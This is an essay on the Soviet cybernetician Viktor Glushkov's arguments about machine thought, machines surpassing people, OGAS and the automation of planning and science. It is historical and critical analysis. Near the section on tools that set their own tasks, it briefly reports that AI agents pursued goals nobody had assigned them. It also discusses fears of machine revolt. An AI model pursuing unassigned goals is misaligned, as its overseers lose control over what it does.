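# Viktor Glushkov on the limits of machine intelligence and the partnership of people and computers

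## Who was Glushkov, and why did he think machines could think?

Viktor Glushkov (1923–1982) was a Soviet mathematician who began in algebra, turned to computers in the 1950s and later directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv. He defined cybernetics as the science of the general laws by which complex control systems transform information, whether they are machines, organisms or economies. His institute grew out of a computing centre that built the digital computer "Kiev" and a control machine that a Ukrainian steelworks was testing in 1962. By then Glushkov was a vice-president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences. Many people know him mainly for OGAS, a nationwide automated system for managing the Soviet economy, which the state never built as he planned.

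Glushkov also wrote about philosophy. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi (2022), in *Evolution of Philosophical and Socio-Economic Views of Academician Victor Glushkov*, count some twenty articles of his on philosophical questions, three of them in *Voprosy filosofii*, the main Soviet philosophy journal. He had no formal training in the subject. By his own account, he read Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* in the eighth grade, refusing to stop until he understood every term, and read Hegel's history of philosophy and philosophy of nature before the tenth. In his articles, he argued that a machine can reproduce any form of human thought.

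### From pseudoscience to Party favour

Ten years earlier he would have had trouble publishing it. *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) describes how, at the start of the 1950s, philosophy journals and the popular press denounced cybernetics as an obscurantist "bourgeois pseudoscience", as part of the anti-American campaigns of Stalin's last years. One of these attacks, *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve", reprinted in 2023), opens with a complaint that bourgeois theorists make a fetish of technology to defend capitalism. The critics objected to cybernetics as a general science that described brains and machines in the same terms. Their campaign did not slow the building of computers, which the state and the army wanted.

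Soviet attitudes to cybernetics reversed with the thaw. Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov wrote what Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, calls the first positive coverage of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a council on cybernetics under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral. By 1962 Glushkov could open an article in *Kommunist Ukrainy*, a Party journal, by quoting the new Party programme, then place cybernetics in the front rank of the struggle for communism.

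Official favour had limits. On 6 April 1961 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University, and a popular magazine prepared a write-up. When Berg made inquiries, Kolmogorov replied carefully in *Письмо А. И. Бергу* ("Letter to A. I. Berg", 1961) that he expected his theses to cause a dispute and saw nothing criminal in the write-up. He added that the editors would listen if the president of the Academy found publication inadmissible. The magazine published the write-up that autumn.

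A lecture on automata needed this kind of handling because both sides took their arguments from Marxist materialism. If thought is what matter does when organised in the right way, it is hard to see why only one kind of matter could think. Kolmogorov said he knew of no well-grounded objection, within a materialist outlook, to creating thinking beings artificially. But *dialectical* materialism also teaches that new qualities appear at each level of organisation, and that human consciousness grew out of labour and social life. On that reading, calling the brain a machine meant returning to the crude mechanical materialism of the eighteenth century. Kirtchik finds the second view among enthusiasts of cybernetics as well as orthodox philosophers, which suggests that it was more than a leftover of the old campaign. A 1964 CIA report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, treated the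 open quarrel as a rare and significant example of intellectual freedom in the country.

### The argument of 1962

Glushkov's article in *Kommunist Ukrainy* appeared in English as *Cybernetics, a Powerful Factor in Scientific Technical Progress* (1963). Most of it concerns planning and industry, but near the start he explains why he believes automation could extend to all intellectual work.

Glushkov begins with what control systems have in common. Each receives information from the thing it controls, processes it by prescribed rules, and sends the result back. He counts sunlight and the noise of a waterfall as information, as well as messages with a meaning. He concedes that a nervous system, an automatic regulator and an economy differ enormously in kind, but leaves those differences to physiology, engineering and the social sciences.

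Glushkov argues that any information, whether pictures, sounds or text, can be put into a single form, such as numbers. Any rules for processing information, however complex, are combinations of a relatively small number of elementary rules, which are the same for mathematics and grammar. A universal digital computer can carry out all of these elementary rules in any sequence. In his view, human intellectual activity is ultimately the transformation of information, so anyone who wants to automate an intellectual process must establish the rules it follows and then write them as a sequence of elementary ones. The second step is programming, which Glushkov says can always be done, though it usually takes skilled people a lot of work.

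Suppose, for example, that a machine has to do a clerk's job of putting surnames in alphabetical order. Each letter is given a number, and the machine subtracts the first letter of one surname from the first letter of the surname after it. If the result is zero, it moves to the next letter; if it is negative, it swaps the names; otherwise it leaves them in place. Programmers call the "if" a conditional transfer, an instruction that chooses the next step based on the last result. Nothing in the machine is specific to surnames, and the same few operations could be used to calculate a payroll or parse a sentence.

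### What universality gives, and what it leaves out

About 25 years earlier, in 1936, Alan Turing had described a single machine that can carry out any procedure someone can state as an exact, finite list of steps, given enough time and memory. This strong result justifies Glushkov's confidence about elementary rules, but it applies only to procedures that somebody has already stated. It does not show that a person who recognises a face is following such a procedure, or that anyone can discover the procedure. The premise that thinking transforms information is not enough to show this either, since a process can follow a law that nobody is able to write down.

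Glushkov's claim that existing computers are "capable in principle of any transformation of information" is also false if taken literally. Logicians had known since the 1930s of well-defined problems that no algorithm solves, and some Soviet-bloc writers took this to be the fundamental limit of the machine. Tondl (1963), in *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky*, a Czech survey of the dispute over Kolmogorov's lecture, replied that people cannot solve such problems either. People who lack a general method use approximation or trial and error, and a machine can imitate that as well. Kolmogorov had similarly replied that the objection credits human beings with an infinite store of truths and an unlimited capacity for calculation. To live up to that picture, he joked, humanity would have to settle the stars and hand its calculations down the generations. Undecidable problems therefore do not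 separate people from computers, but they do require Glushkov to narrow his claim to "any transformation for which there is an algorithm", which leaves the problem of finding the algorithm.

Kolmogorov described another limit, which applies even to finite problems. Three two-way switches have eight joint settings, which anyone can list. As elements are added, the number of combinations soon exceeds what any conceivable device could search. A problem that can be solved only by searching through them all will therefore stay beyond machines at any level of technology, a limit that Turing's phrase "given enough time" leaves out.

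Translation was the test case of the day, and in 1962 Glushkov thought the basic principles of machine translation were already clear. Kolmogorov was more guarded in a lecture reprinted in *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968). He said a machine might translate faultlessly only to and from Latin, because Latin grammar has rules that are complete and unambiguous enough. Speakers of a living language can recognize a well-formed sentence, but nobody could yet pass that knowledge on to a machine. In recollections quoted by Pikhorovych and Samarskyi, Glushkov mocks the scientists who had promised, in the late 1950s, machines better than professional translators within five years. He says he made no such predictions, perhaps because he had studied philosophy. His 1962 article indeed sets no date for translation.

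The premise can be weakened a little, because a person need not write down every rule if the machine can find some of them. Berg and colleagues mention devices that compile their own programs or discover a shorter method after solving a number of similar problems. The premise then requires only that somebody supply either the rules or a way of finding them. This weaker version is easier to believe, but it is still an assumption about thought rather than a theorem about computers.

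### The reply of 1963

Glushkov took up the difficulty in "Thinking and Cybernetics", published in the first issue of *Voprosy filosofii* for 1963 and summarized closely in *Folyóiratismertetések* (1963), a Hungarian review of philosophical journals. The claim is narrower than it had been in the Party journal. In this account, cybernetics studies only the informational aspect of thinking, not its physiology or its social side. Studying that aspect means disregarding most properties of whatever carries the information, and how much can be disregarded depends on the task.

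This is the idea of information modelling: reproducing how a system handles information without reproducing what it is made of. He returned to it in issue no. 10 of the same journal, in "The Epistemological Nature of Information Modelling", where he describes the newer models of natural science as dynamic. They capture the behaviour and functions of an object more than its material structure, so one can call them functional models, as against the structural kind that give a static description. (Pikhorovych and Samarskyi also list "The Modelling of Thought Processes", from *Priroda*, 1963, no. 2, with an English translation numbered JPRS 18873, but give only the title.)

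In the January article, Glushkov asks how far human language and thought can be formalised. He does not rule out completely formalising a language as it stands at one moment, though the living language would then drift away from that description. He is more cautious about thought. He argues that no single fixed formal system can capture all of thinking, or even the part people ordinarily call logical, because thinking is bound up with active intervention in the world, which mathematical logic does not cover. Cybernetics, he argues, gives a different answer from logic, because artificial systems can in principle model the informational aspect of any form of human thought.

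The answer then depends on whether the rules of thought are finite in number. If they are, people will one day know them all and can build a system that behaves, informationally, just as a human being does, provided they also model every influence acting on that human being. If the rules are infinite in number, an exact model would take infinite time to build, and every actual model would fall short. Glushkov leans towards thinking they are finite. The brain has a finite number of neurons and they work discretely, so it is "not without foundation" to suppose that its most essential workings follow a finite set of rules. He adds that nobody knows enough about the brain to be sure. Even if the rules are infinite in number, he thinks, modelling enough of the important ones would make the model's behaviour match the brain's for longer and longer periods.

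Glushkov's admission of ignorance is to his credit, but his argument needs a compact set of rules, and counting neurons does not show that there is one. Tondl puts the neurons of the cortex at about ten billion. If each could only be on or off, the number of joint states would be 2 to the power of ten billion, which has about three billion digits. A rule book with an entry for every state would be finite, but nobody could ever write it. Kolmogorov also thought that living organisms mix discrete with continuous mechanisms, and strict causation with chance. He nevertheless held that the discrete mechanisms play the leading role, and that they face no limit in principle that continuous ones escape.

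Others denied that the gap would close at all. In a polemic against Kolmogorov that Tondl reports, Ivan Artobolevsky and Aron Kobrinsky predicted that the more human qualities people put into automata, the more exactly they would see what was missing, and the more important the missing things would turn out to be. Tondl comments that technology has always developed this way. A steam hammer does the work of a fist far better than a stone hammer does, but looks much less like a fist. Because Glushkov modelled functions, a growing difference in what machines can do would count against his view, but a growing difference in mechanism would not. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky themselves expected automata to do more and more.

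### Is a model of a thinker a thinker?

By the summer of 1962, the claim that models could reproduce complex intellectual activity was no longer very controversial among specialists. According to the CIA report, participants at a Moscow conference that June generally agreed with it and argued more sharply about whether machines could outdo their makers or be conscious. Kolmogorov went furthest, saying that a sufficiently complete model of a living being is rightly called a living being, and that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being is a thinking being. This depends on defining thinking by function. He suggested that a material system should count as thinking if it can discuss the problems of modern science or literature intelligently.

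Glushkov claimed less than this. He said that a machine can reproduce any form of thought *in an informational model*, which leaves open whether the machine thinks. In the January 1963 article he also wrote that on Earth life and consciousness arose, and could only have arisen, as the form in which protein bodies exist. But Kolmogorov expected less of cybernetics in practice than Glushkov did. In his fourth thesis he warned that its real successes were much more modest than they appeared in popular books, and Kirtchik quotes him calling himself "a big sceptic" in practice.

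The engineer and science-fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov attacked the inference that a machine that models thinking must itself think in his 1961 story "The Game", which Kirtchik retells. Fourteen hundred young mathematicians in a stadium pass zeros and ones to one another according to fixed instructions. After some hours they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian without any of them knowing it. Dneprov concludes that even the most subtle imitation of thinking is not thinking. (John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980 is much the same.) The story does not refute Glushkov's guarded formula, because the stadium did produce the translation. It also relies on a doubtful inference from the parts to the whole when used against Kolmogorov. No single neuron understands Portuguese either, and Kolmogorov's second thesis was that a very large system of elements,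 each doing only arithmetic, can acquire new qualities.

Berg held the opposite view. In 1962 he wrote that machines do not think and never will, because only the living nerve cells of a human brain can do so. Six years later he, the philosopher Ernest Kolman and the writer Viktor Pekelis gave a different reason in the foreword to their collection. They wrote that intelligence is a relative concept that applies only to social objects and has no meaning outside society. In their view, a machine acts only because people have built it for a purpose and put that purpose into its program, and this is true even of a machine that writes programs itself. They added that nobody could yet prove that an artificial thinking being is possible.

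If intelligence requires society, a machine alone on an empty planet has none, but computers work among people, on problems that people set and in languages that people made. Excluding them requires the further premise that a machine can only ever be an instrument and never a participant in social life, and the foreword asserts this more than it argues for it. Kolman's own essay in the same volume comes closer to the weak point in Glushkov's reasoning. He writes that a tremendous area of brain function resists formal description, and that nobody can hand over to a machine what they cannot describe formally. He allows that this limitation may be temporary, and asks only that people who expect it to disappear admit that they are offering a hypothesis.

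### One brain, or many people

Pikhorovych and Samarskyi raise the social objection against Glushkov by name. They say he shared the most absurd prejudices of his time about thinking, chiefly that consciousness is a function of the individual brain, so that whoever reproduces the working of a brain will have artificial intelligence. They hold that thought belongs to human practice as a whole. Evald Ilyenkov, the philosopher who argued this most forcefully in the 1960s, held that intelligence comes from the social and material activity of generations. In 1966 he argued that the problem of "man and machine" is really about the relation of people to one another, with machines in between.

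The charge has some merit. When Glushkov argues from the number of neurons to the number of rules, he is clearly looking for the rules of thought in a single brain, and a person's language, mathematics and sense of what is worth asking did not originate there. Yet Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote no passage in which he says that consciousness is a function of the single brain. The prejudice also had respectable backing. Berg and colleagues cite Lenin for the view that consciousness is a function of the "special complex bit of matter" called the human brain, though they add that the brain is also a product of social labour. It is also not obvious that the objection defeats the universality argument. If some of the rules lie in grammar books, laboratories and the habits of a trade, that changes where one has to look for them, and they may even be easier to write down than the rules in the neurons.

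The two critics concede that Glushkov, by bringing practical use into the definition of thinking, rediscovered what the German idealists and Marx already knew, that people come to know a thing by changing it. They think this fully makes up for his naivety about the brain. The passage they rely on says that cybernetics raised the question of modelling thought and using the models to automate mental work, as well as the older question of explaining what thought is. Read plainly, the passage sets a task for a science and does not define thinking. Glushkov's January 1963 article supports the critics' reading better, because there he gives the tie between thought and practice as a reason why no fixed formal system can contain thought.

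## Could a machine become cleverer than the people who made it?

Glushkov thought a machine could outdo the person who programmed it, and could outdo any group of people at a particular kind of work, but he denied that it could be cleverer than humanity as a whole. He made these claims in his talk "Thinking and Cybernetics" at the Moscow conference of 1962, which drew more than a thousand people. Semkov (1962), in *The Philosophical Questions of Cybernetics*, summarised the talk for the journal of the Academy of Sciences. The American translation of Semkov's summary, marked as an unedited rough draft, dates the conference to 1–2 July, while the CIA report puts it in June. The Russian names of the two months differ by one letter, so one of the dates is probably a mistake.

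### The teacher and the program

At the conference, the neurophysiologist Pyotr Anokhin argued that a machine can only solve problems people give it, using methods people have put into it. Ada Lovelace had written much the same in 1843 about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. If they were right, a machine might work faster than its maker but could never be cleverer, because everything in it came from the maker.

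Glushkov said that the question had to be considered dialectically, but his reasoning does not depend on dialectics. Teaching a machine means giving it a program. The English text of his next step is garbled, but he seems to have meant that a person can teach a machine to do something they could not do unaided. For example, a person can write down the rules for a calculation of a trillion steps but would not live long enough to finish it by hand. A machine can therefore establish facts that its maker did not know. Glushkov said that even the simplest programs with a conditional transfer make this possible, and that the possibility grows as programs become more complex.

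A small example, not Glushkov's own, shows why conditional transfer matters. The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41 when n is 0, 43 when n is 1 and 47 when n is 2. All three are prime numbers, divisible only by 1 and themselves. Suppose a programmer wants to find the first n for which the formula does not give a prime. The program starts with n = 0, works out the value, and divides it by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. If a division leaves no remainder, the program prints n and stops. Otherwise, it adds 1 to n and repeats the test.

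The program finds a prime for every n from 0 to 39, where the value is 1601. At n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41², and the program stops after 847 divisions. In his 1962 article in *Kommunist Ukrainy*, Glushkov wrote that the computer "Kiev" did arithmetic about 200,000 times faster than an experienced operator with a desk calculator. If the operator took ten seconds over each division, the search would take more than two hours by hand and a few hundredths of a second on the "Kiev". The programmer wrote only a handful of instructions and, because of the "if", did not need to know where the search would end or choose the number of repetitions in advance.

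But a machine can find a new fact without being clever. Someone who writes the value at n = 40 as 40 × 41 + 41 can see without a search that it equals 41 × 41. That does not prove that the forty earlier values are prime, so the program still did useful work, but it did so without detecting the pattern. A thermometer also provides facts that its maker did not have. Glushkov needed more than a conditional transfer to show that a machine can be cleverer than its maker.

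Glushkov and A. A. Feldbaum, a specialist in automation, gave Anokhin a more direct answer. They pointed out that some existing machines, while solving one complicated problem, could independently pose and solve a series of smaller ones. Anokhin could have replied that people still set the main problem and supplied the method for generating the others. That reply becomes weaker the more general the method is, because the people who supply it know less about the problems it will generate.

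### Better than the planners

Glushkov said that in some fields the possibility of a machine "smarter" than people had gone from a topic for discussion to a practical problem. His main example was planning the national economy. He said the same was partly true of scientific creativity, especially in the exact deductive sciences.

His article of the same year describes a case from railway design, where engineers can give a line gentler slopes by moving more earth, which makes it more expensive to build but cheaper to run. Staff at the state institute for transport construction used to compare several variants by hand, which took many months for a thousand kilometres of line. In 1961 the institute and Glushkov's computing centre wrote a program that found the cheapest variant in two hours on the "Kiev" computer. By their calculations, its routes were on average ten percent cheaper than those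 the institute had designed by hand, saving about ten million roubles on a thousand kilometres. Another program produced a plan for transporting sugar beet in south-western Ukraine that was eight percent more economical than the official planners' version.

The railway savings were calculated figures, reported by the people who had written the program. They also depend on a narrow definition of "better". People decided that the best railway was the one with the lowest total cost, and the machine looked for the minimum. It can hardly have tried every possible profile, because the number of combinations would have exceeded the limit that Kolmogorov described. People presumably supplied a way to rule out most of them without examining them. None of this refutes Glushkov, who claimed only that machines could outdo people in certain areas.

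Others wanted such machines too. The CIA report says that Soviet researchers generally thought the human brain had reached certain limits of memory and speed, and that a perfect copy of it would have the same limits. They therefore thought harder problems would require machine "brains" better than human ones. The report quotes Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who wanted engineers to copy nature "creatively rather than literally".

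### An evolution inside the computer

Glushkov's boldest claim at the conference would, if true, refute Anokhin's objection. He proposed giving a machine the basic laws by which life develops: heredity, mutation and natural selection. In theory, he said, people could then make it go through all the stages of evolution, purely on the level of information, up to "as high a form" of consciousness as they liked. The programmer would write rules for copying simple organisms, introducing small errors into the copies and removing the less successful ones. Everything else, including intelligence and any method of solving problems, would have to come from running those rules for long enough.

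The reasoning is attractive because evolution has already produced conscious beings without a designer. It also relies on the universality argument that if evolution follows rules, a universal computer can follow them too. But the three laws are not a complete set of rules. Selection needs an environment in which some organisms do better than others, and in the English translation Glushkov leaves out information about physical processes on Earth. If the translation is right, the programmer would have to invent a world for the organisms, and a simple world might favour only simple organisms. Evolution also need not produce consciousness. Bacteria have flourished for billions of years without developing anything like a human mind, so running the program for longer would not guarantee a higher form of consciousness "as desired".

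Size is another difficulty. In his own report to the conference, Kolmogorov described work with Yu. Ofman on automata made of a fixed number of simple elements. They asked whether one such automaton could simulate the development of any self-building system with fewer than a given number of elements. Semkov's summary of Glushkov omits this size limit, which matters a great deal for a simulation of the whole history of life.

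Glushkov also said that the Computing Centre of the Ukrainian Academy had carried out a similar experiment "on a limited level", with very interesting results. Semkov does not name the computer or describe the simulated organisms, the rule of selection or the results. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he recorded in January 1982, Glushkov recalls that the centre planned to start with a factory-built Ural-1, the "Kiev" and the older MESM. Any evolution simulated on such machines would have been very limited.

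Other researchers were doing similar work, including Nils Aall Barricelli at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, who had been publishing numerical examples of evolution since 1954. He began *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*, which reached its journal in November 1961, by warning readers that his numerical organisms were not alive in the usual sense. Glushkov's claim about consciousness went far beyond anything a small experiment of this kind could support. It has to be judged as an argument about what is possible in principle, and even then it extends only to consciousness in an informational model.

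### Humanity together with its machines

Semkov's summary ends with a prediction that people's automatic helpers will perceive and use a growing share of the regularities of the world, "surpassing" human consciousness. This could be a forecast of superhuman minds, but the Russian may have meant "bypassing", in which case machines would find and use regularities without any person becoming aware of them. It is impossible to tell which from the English alone. In a similar 1963 passage quoted by Pikhorovych and Samarskyi, Glushkov says only that automatic helpers will do a growing share of the work of managing the economy and developing science. He then reserves the most important part of the process of knowing for people, and according to the CIA report, he said much the same at the conference.

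The 1963 passage comes from a text with the same title as the talk. Besides the *Voprosy filosofii* article, which ran to thirteen pages, Glushkov published a piece called "Thinking and Cybernetics" in the newspaper *Izvestia* on 4 July. Pikhorovych and Samarskyi quote from a 2003 reprint that fills only four pages, so it probably reproduces the newspaper piece, though it could be a shortened version of the article. (The collection *Kibernetika, myshlenie, zhizn*, "Cybernetics, Thinking, Life", which appeared in 1964 and drew mainly on the conference, has a paper of his with a different title, "On Cybernetics as a Science".)

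In the reprinted text, Glushkov argues that machines, however "clever" they become, will always be creations of human genius. He says collective human reason must always include whatever people have created to strengthen their intellectual power, so no machine can be cleverer than humanity as a whole.

Glushkov's conclusion follows from his definition. If collective reason means everything that people and their machines can work out together, it already includes whatever a new machine can work out. No future machine could prove him wrong, so his argument gives no basis for predictions about machines. If a chess program beat every living player, humanity would by his definition still be as good at chess as the program, because the program belongs to humanity. People who worry about clever machines usually want to know whether machines could outthink people who have no machines to help them,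 and his argument leaves that question open.

It makes sense to define human reason broadly, because people have long done much of their thinking with writing, numerals and libraries. Few could multiply two ten-digit numbers without a pencil, and it would be odd to count the pencil as part of human reason but not the computer. The definition also counts against Pikhorovych and Samarskyi's charge that Glushkov placed thought in the single brain, since here he is describing a reason that many people share. But he goes on to say that human reason is truly all-powerful and invincible only if it includes these creations. He seems to have chosen the definition partly because it guaranteed the answer.

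The argument also assumes that a whole is at least as clever as its cleverest part, but a committee can ignore the genius among its members. Humanity can do what a machine can do only if people can get the machine to do it for them and can use the result. Glushkov includes in collective human reason the things that people have made *to strengthen* their intellectual power, and a machine that worked against them would not strengthen it. Whether such a machine belongs to collective human reason therefore depends on who controls it, which can't be settled by definition.

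### Tools that set their own tasks

In the same text, Glushkov made a separate argument about who would be in charge. He wrote that as long as human society exists, machines will be, in the social sense, only tools that people use to multiply their power over nature. Pikhorovich, one of the same two critics, likewise writes in *Glushkov and His Ideas* (2022) that the machine strengthens the brain as a hammer strengthens the hand or a microscope the eye, and so does not compete with its user.

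The comparison simplifies Glushkov's position. He conceded that people could quite conceivably create machines and programs that set tasks for themselves and for one another, which no hammer or microscope does. He reserved for people the choice of the most general tasks, those of transforming nature and developing society. His view therefore depends on a boundary between general tasks and the smaller ones that serve them, but he does not explain in the passage how to draw it. A machine given a very general task may have to choose many smaller ones, some of which could affect people's lives as much as the general task itself.

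His qualification "for as long as human society lives" weakens the claim further. Those who feared machines feared that machines would end human society. If that happened, Glushkov's sentence would still be true, because it covers only the time before.

The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had pursued goals nobody had assigned them. This supports Glushkov's concession that machines may set their own tasks, and it counts against Anokhin's view that they can only work on problems people give them. It also casts doubt on the claim that machines remain mere tools, since people ordinarily expect a tool to serve its user's purpose. It does not affect the argument from collective reason, which is true by definition, and the agents did not take over choosing society's general goals.

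### The fear of a machine revolt

Pikhorovych and Samarskyi praise Glushkov for refusing to join either of two camps of cybernetics enthusiasts. In their terms, "cyber-optimists" promised that machines were cleverer than people and would do everything for them, and "cyber-pessimists" frightened people with a revolt of the robots. Glushkov shared some of the optimists' expectations, since he thought machines would take over more and more of science and management. He had less in common with the pessimists, and explained why at the end of his 1962 article.

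Glushkov wrote that only the social sciences, and not cybernetics alone, can explain how people and intelligent machines will get on, because the relationship depends first of all on the structure of society, not on human physiology or the machine's technical characteristics. He argued that under capitalism, machines put people out of work in offices as well as factories. In his account, "bourgeois" sociologists cannot explain this, so they conclude that the average person will have no place in the age of cybernetics, and some predict that machines will destroy mankind and set up a "society" of their own. Under communism, he wrote, people would use every machine, however intelligent, only for human welfare.

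Glushkov was largely right about employment. A program that lays out a railway in two hours can put a planning staff out of work or free them for other tasks, depending on who employs them and on what terms. His promise about communist society is harder to accept. Pikhorovich records that several defence ministries later invited Glushkov to guide them in introducing automated control systems. A Soviet reader might have counted defence as part of human welfare, but people on the other side of a war would not have agreed.

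A machine can also do harm that nobody intended. Whether it does depends not only on the social order but also on how people have built and programmed it, which Glushkov had put second. His own talk at the conference gives a reason for concern, because a program that can establish facts its maker did not know can also take steps its maker did not expect. A mind that had evolved inside a computer would be even harder to predict. Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics, had warned in 1960 that machines might act too fast for people to step in, so people should be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. A communist planning office could give a machine the wrong purpose as easily as a capitalist firm could.

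Glushkov answers such fears by saying that machines will always remain, historically, the product of human labour and genius. But a thing's origin does not determine its later relation to its maker; children, for example, do not always do as their parents wish.

The claim that the fear reflects capitalism explains why people might believe in a machine revolt, but it does not show that they are mistaken. The idea also had an audience in the Soviet Union. In "Crabs on the Island", a 1958 story by Anatoly Dneprov, an inventor lets small metal machines copy themselves and compete for material, hoping to breed a better weapon, and the last of them kills him. Glushkov could have pointed out that Dneprov's inventor is a weapons designer from the capitalist world. Yet his explanation supports the pessimists more than he seems to have noticed, because if capitalism does set machines against people,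 those living under it have good reason to be afraid.

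## Which intellectual and creative work did he expect machines to take over?

Glushkov expected machines to take over accounting and planning, and after that a large part of science. In his 1962 article in *Kommunist Ukrainy*, he argued that this was necessary because the country, and later the world, would otherwise run out of people to do the work.

### Running out of people

Glushkov began by noting that new equipment had raised productivity in some branches of industry, farming and transport by tens or even hundreds of times over the previous 25 to 30 years, while planners and bookkeepers still used the abacus. Replacing it with a desk calculator helped only a little. Hiring more staff was a poor solution, because the amount of information an office can process grows much more slowly than its staff. He did not explain why, but it is probably because clerks in a bigger office spend more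 of their time informing one another. He wrote that, by preliminary figures, if the Soviet Union met its new tasks only by adding administrative staff, its entire adult population would have to work in administration, planning and accounting by 1980.

Glushkov accepted that better organisation would help, but only partly, because a person without technical aids can absorb and remember only a limited amount of information in a working day. He thought overload was already causing delays and mistakes, especially in supplying enterprises with materials.

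Glushkov estimated that if the number of scientific workers kept growing at the same rate, everyone in the world would be doing scientific work within 100 to 150 years. He did not show his working, but plausible figures for the time give a similar range. If one million of the world's three billion people were researchers and their number doubled every 10 to 12 years, it would have to grow 3,000-fold to include everyone. That would take about 11.55 doublings (log₂ 3,000), or roughly 115 to 140 years.

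Starting with as few as 100,000 researchers would add only 33 to 40 years to the process. But the calculation assumes a constant three billion people, when the population was growing by about two percent a year and so doubling every 35 years. If that growth continued, the researchers would need about 160 to 210 years to catch up.

An extrapolation like this proves that the growth must slow at some point, but not what will slow it. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, made a similar calculation in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and concluded that the growth of science would level off, whereas Glushkov concluded that machines would have to do more of the research. Glushkov's conclusion follows only if science has to keep up its pace, and he wanted it to go much faster. One million researchers in 1962, doubling at the assumed rate, would have become 25 to 48 million by 2018, but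 UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers that year. The growth slowed well before machines could do much research on their own.

The Soviet Union also reached 1980 without automating its planning as Glushkov wanted, yet its miners and farmers had not had to become accountants. Planners could use rough totals, leave things out and let enterprises sort out shortages among themselves. His figure supports the narrower claim that people could not plan an economy of that size thoroughly by hand.

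### The information barrier

In the mid-1970s Glushkov made the argument more general in *The Reins of Power*, a book of interviews by Vitaly Moev. As Pikhorovich retells it, an "information barrier" is the point at which an economy becomes too complex for unaided people to manage. Humanity reached one when the clan economy broke up, and got past it by inventing money, trade and hierarchies of managers. Another became visible in the 1930s, when these inventions were no longer enough, and Glushkov thought computers would get people past it.

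He estimated that managing the Soviet economy required 10¹⁴ mathematical operations a year in the 1930s and about 10¹⁶ by the time of the interview. He assumed that a person without a machine performs about a million a year, or one every seven seconds over 2,000 working hours. At that rate, 10¹⁶ operations would take ten billion people, more than twice the world's population at the time. If the "Kiev" was 200,000 times faster than a clerk, some 50,000 machines like it could have done the work in office hours.

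These figures do not fit the forecast he made in 1962. The same division gives 100 million people for the 1930s, roughly the number of adults in the Soviet Union. By this count, the country had reached the point he had forecast for 1980 in the 1930s, yet it went on planning for another forty years. He was probably counting the operations that good management would need, not those actually carried out.

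Economists who favour markets would question whether anybody needs to do all this arithmetic. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let each firm act on what it knows locally, so nobody has to work out the whole plan. Glushkov answered in 1962 that capitalists could not carry out an optimal plan even if a machine found one, and that for them "optimal" meant most profitable. In "Man and Automated Control" (1976) he traced the complexity of management mainly to objective technological causes. If he was right, a market economy would face the same complexity, but that does not show that central calculation is the best way to deal with it.

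Glushkov's practical proposal was OGAS, a unified nationwide system for collecting and processing information. He called for such a system in the 1962 article. In his recordings of January 1982, he says he drafted a computer network between 1962 and 1964 at the request of Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. In recollections that Pikhorovich quotes, Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles and the return at no less than 100 billion over three five-year plans. He warned Kosygin that the work would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes together. Rival economists said their own reform, which judged enterprises largely by sales, would cost only the paper for the decree. The government chose that reform in 1965 and offered Glushkov a reduced programme of separate systems for factories and ministries. One of these systems began operating at a Lviv television plant in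 1967. By Pikhorovich's account, output there rose by 7 percent and stocks fell by 20 percent.

### Railways and sugar beet

Glushkov pointed out that his railway program could save ten million roubles on a thousand kilometres of line, more than the state had spent on his computing centre since it was founded. He also reported that adopting the 1961 plan for transporting sugar beet saved 120,000 roubles and 12,000 freight cars. That comes to ten roubles a car, so he presumably meant journeys rather than vehicles. The beet saving is smaller but in one respect better evidence, because the railway saving was only a calculation.

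An invented example shows why a machine can improve on a sensible planner. Two farms each have 100 tonnes of beet, and two factories can each take 100 tonnes. Moving a tonne from farm A costs 1 rouble to factory P and 2 roubles to factory Q. From farm B it costs 3 roubles to P and 7 to Q. A planner who sends A's beet to the cheaper factory has to send B's to Q, which costs 800 roubles in all. Sending A's beet to Q and B's to P costs only 500. A person can find the cheapest plan by eye for two farms, but not for hundreds of farms and dozens of factories.

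In both of Glushkov's cases, the better solution was the one with the lower total, but he had no such measure for most of the scientific work he went on to discuss. No sum shows which of two physical theories is deeper, or whether an abstract has kept the point of an article. Mathematical proof lies somewhere in between, because a machine can check every step of a fully written-out proof, but logic alone does not determine which theorems are worth proving.

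### Theorems, theories and experiments

In 1962 Glushkov ranked the automation of research directly after the automation of economic management. He expected machines to help prove new theorems and construct new physical theories. He hoped the time was "not too distant" when machines would develop the foundations of mathematics and natural science on a large scale, not just carry out calculations. He wrote that this work was only beginning but had already produced encouraging results, which he did not describe.

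Twenty years later, in the January 1982 recordings, he described how the MIR-2, a computer from his institute, solved integrals by finding substitutions that he thought would defeat some university lecturers. He still called this primitive artificial intelligence, because mathematicians had worked out the formal rules of algebra long before cybernetics. Proofs were harder to automate. He had found classical mathematical logic unsuitable for the task, so his group was developing a "practical" logic, in line with his plan for a proof assistant called the Evidence Algorithm. A machine for automating proofs was still to come.

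Machines have since fulfilled Glushkov's forecast about theorems, but it took decades. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to keep neighbouring countries distinct on any map. They supplied the strategy, and a computer worked through more cases than anyone could check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer can check in full. In 1996 a program by William McCune had found a proof itself, for the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been unsolved since the 1930s. That was 34 years after Glushkov's article, and work on a large scale took longer still. By 2026, AI models were proving long-open conjectures in several branches of mathematics.

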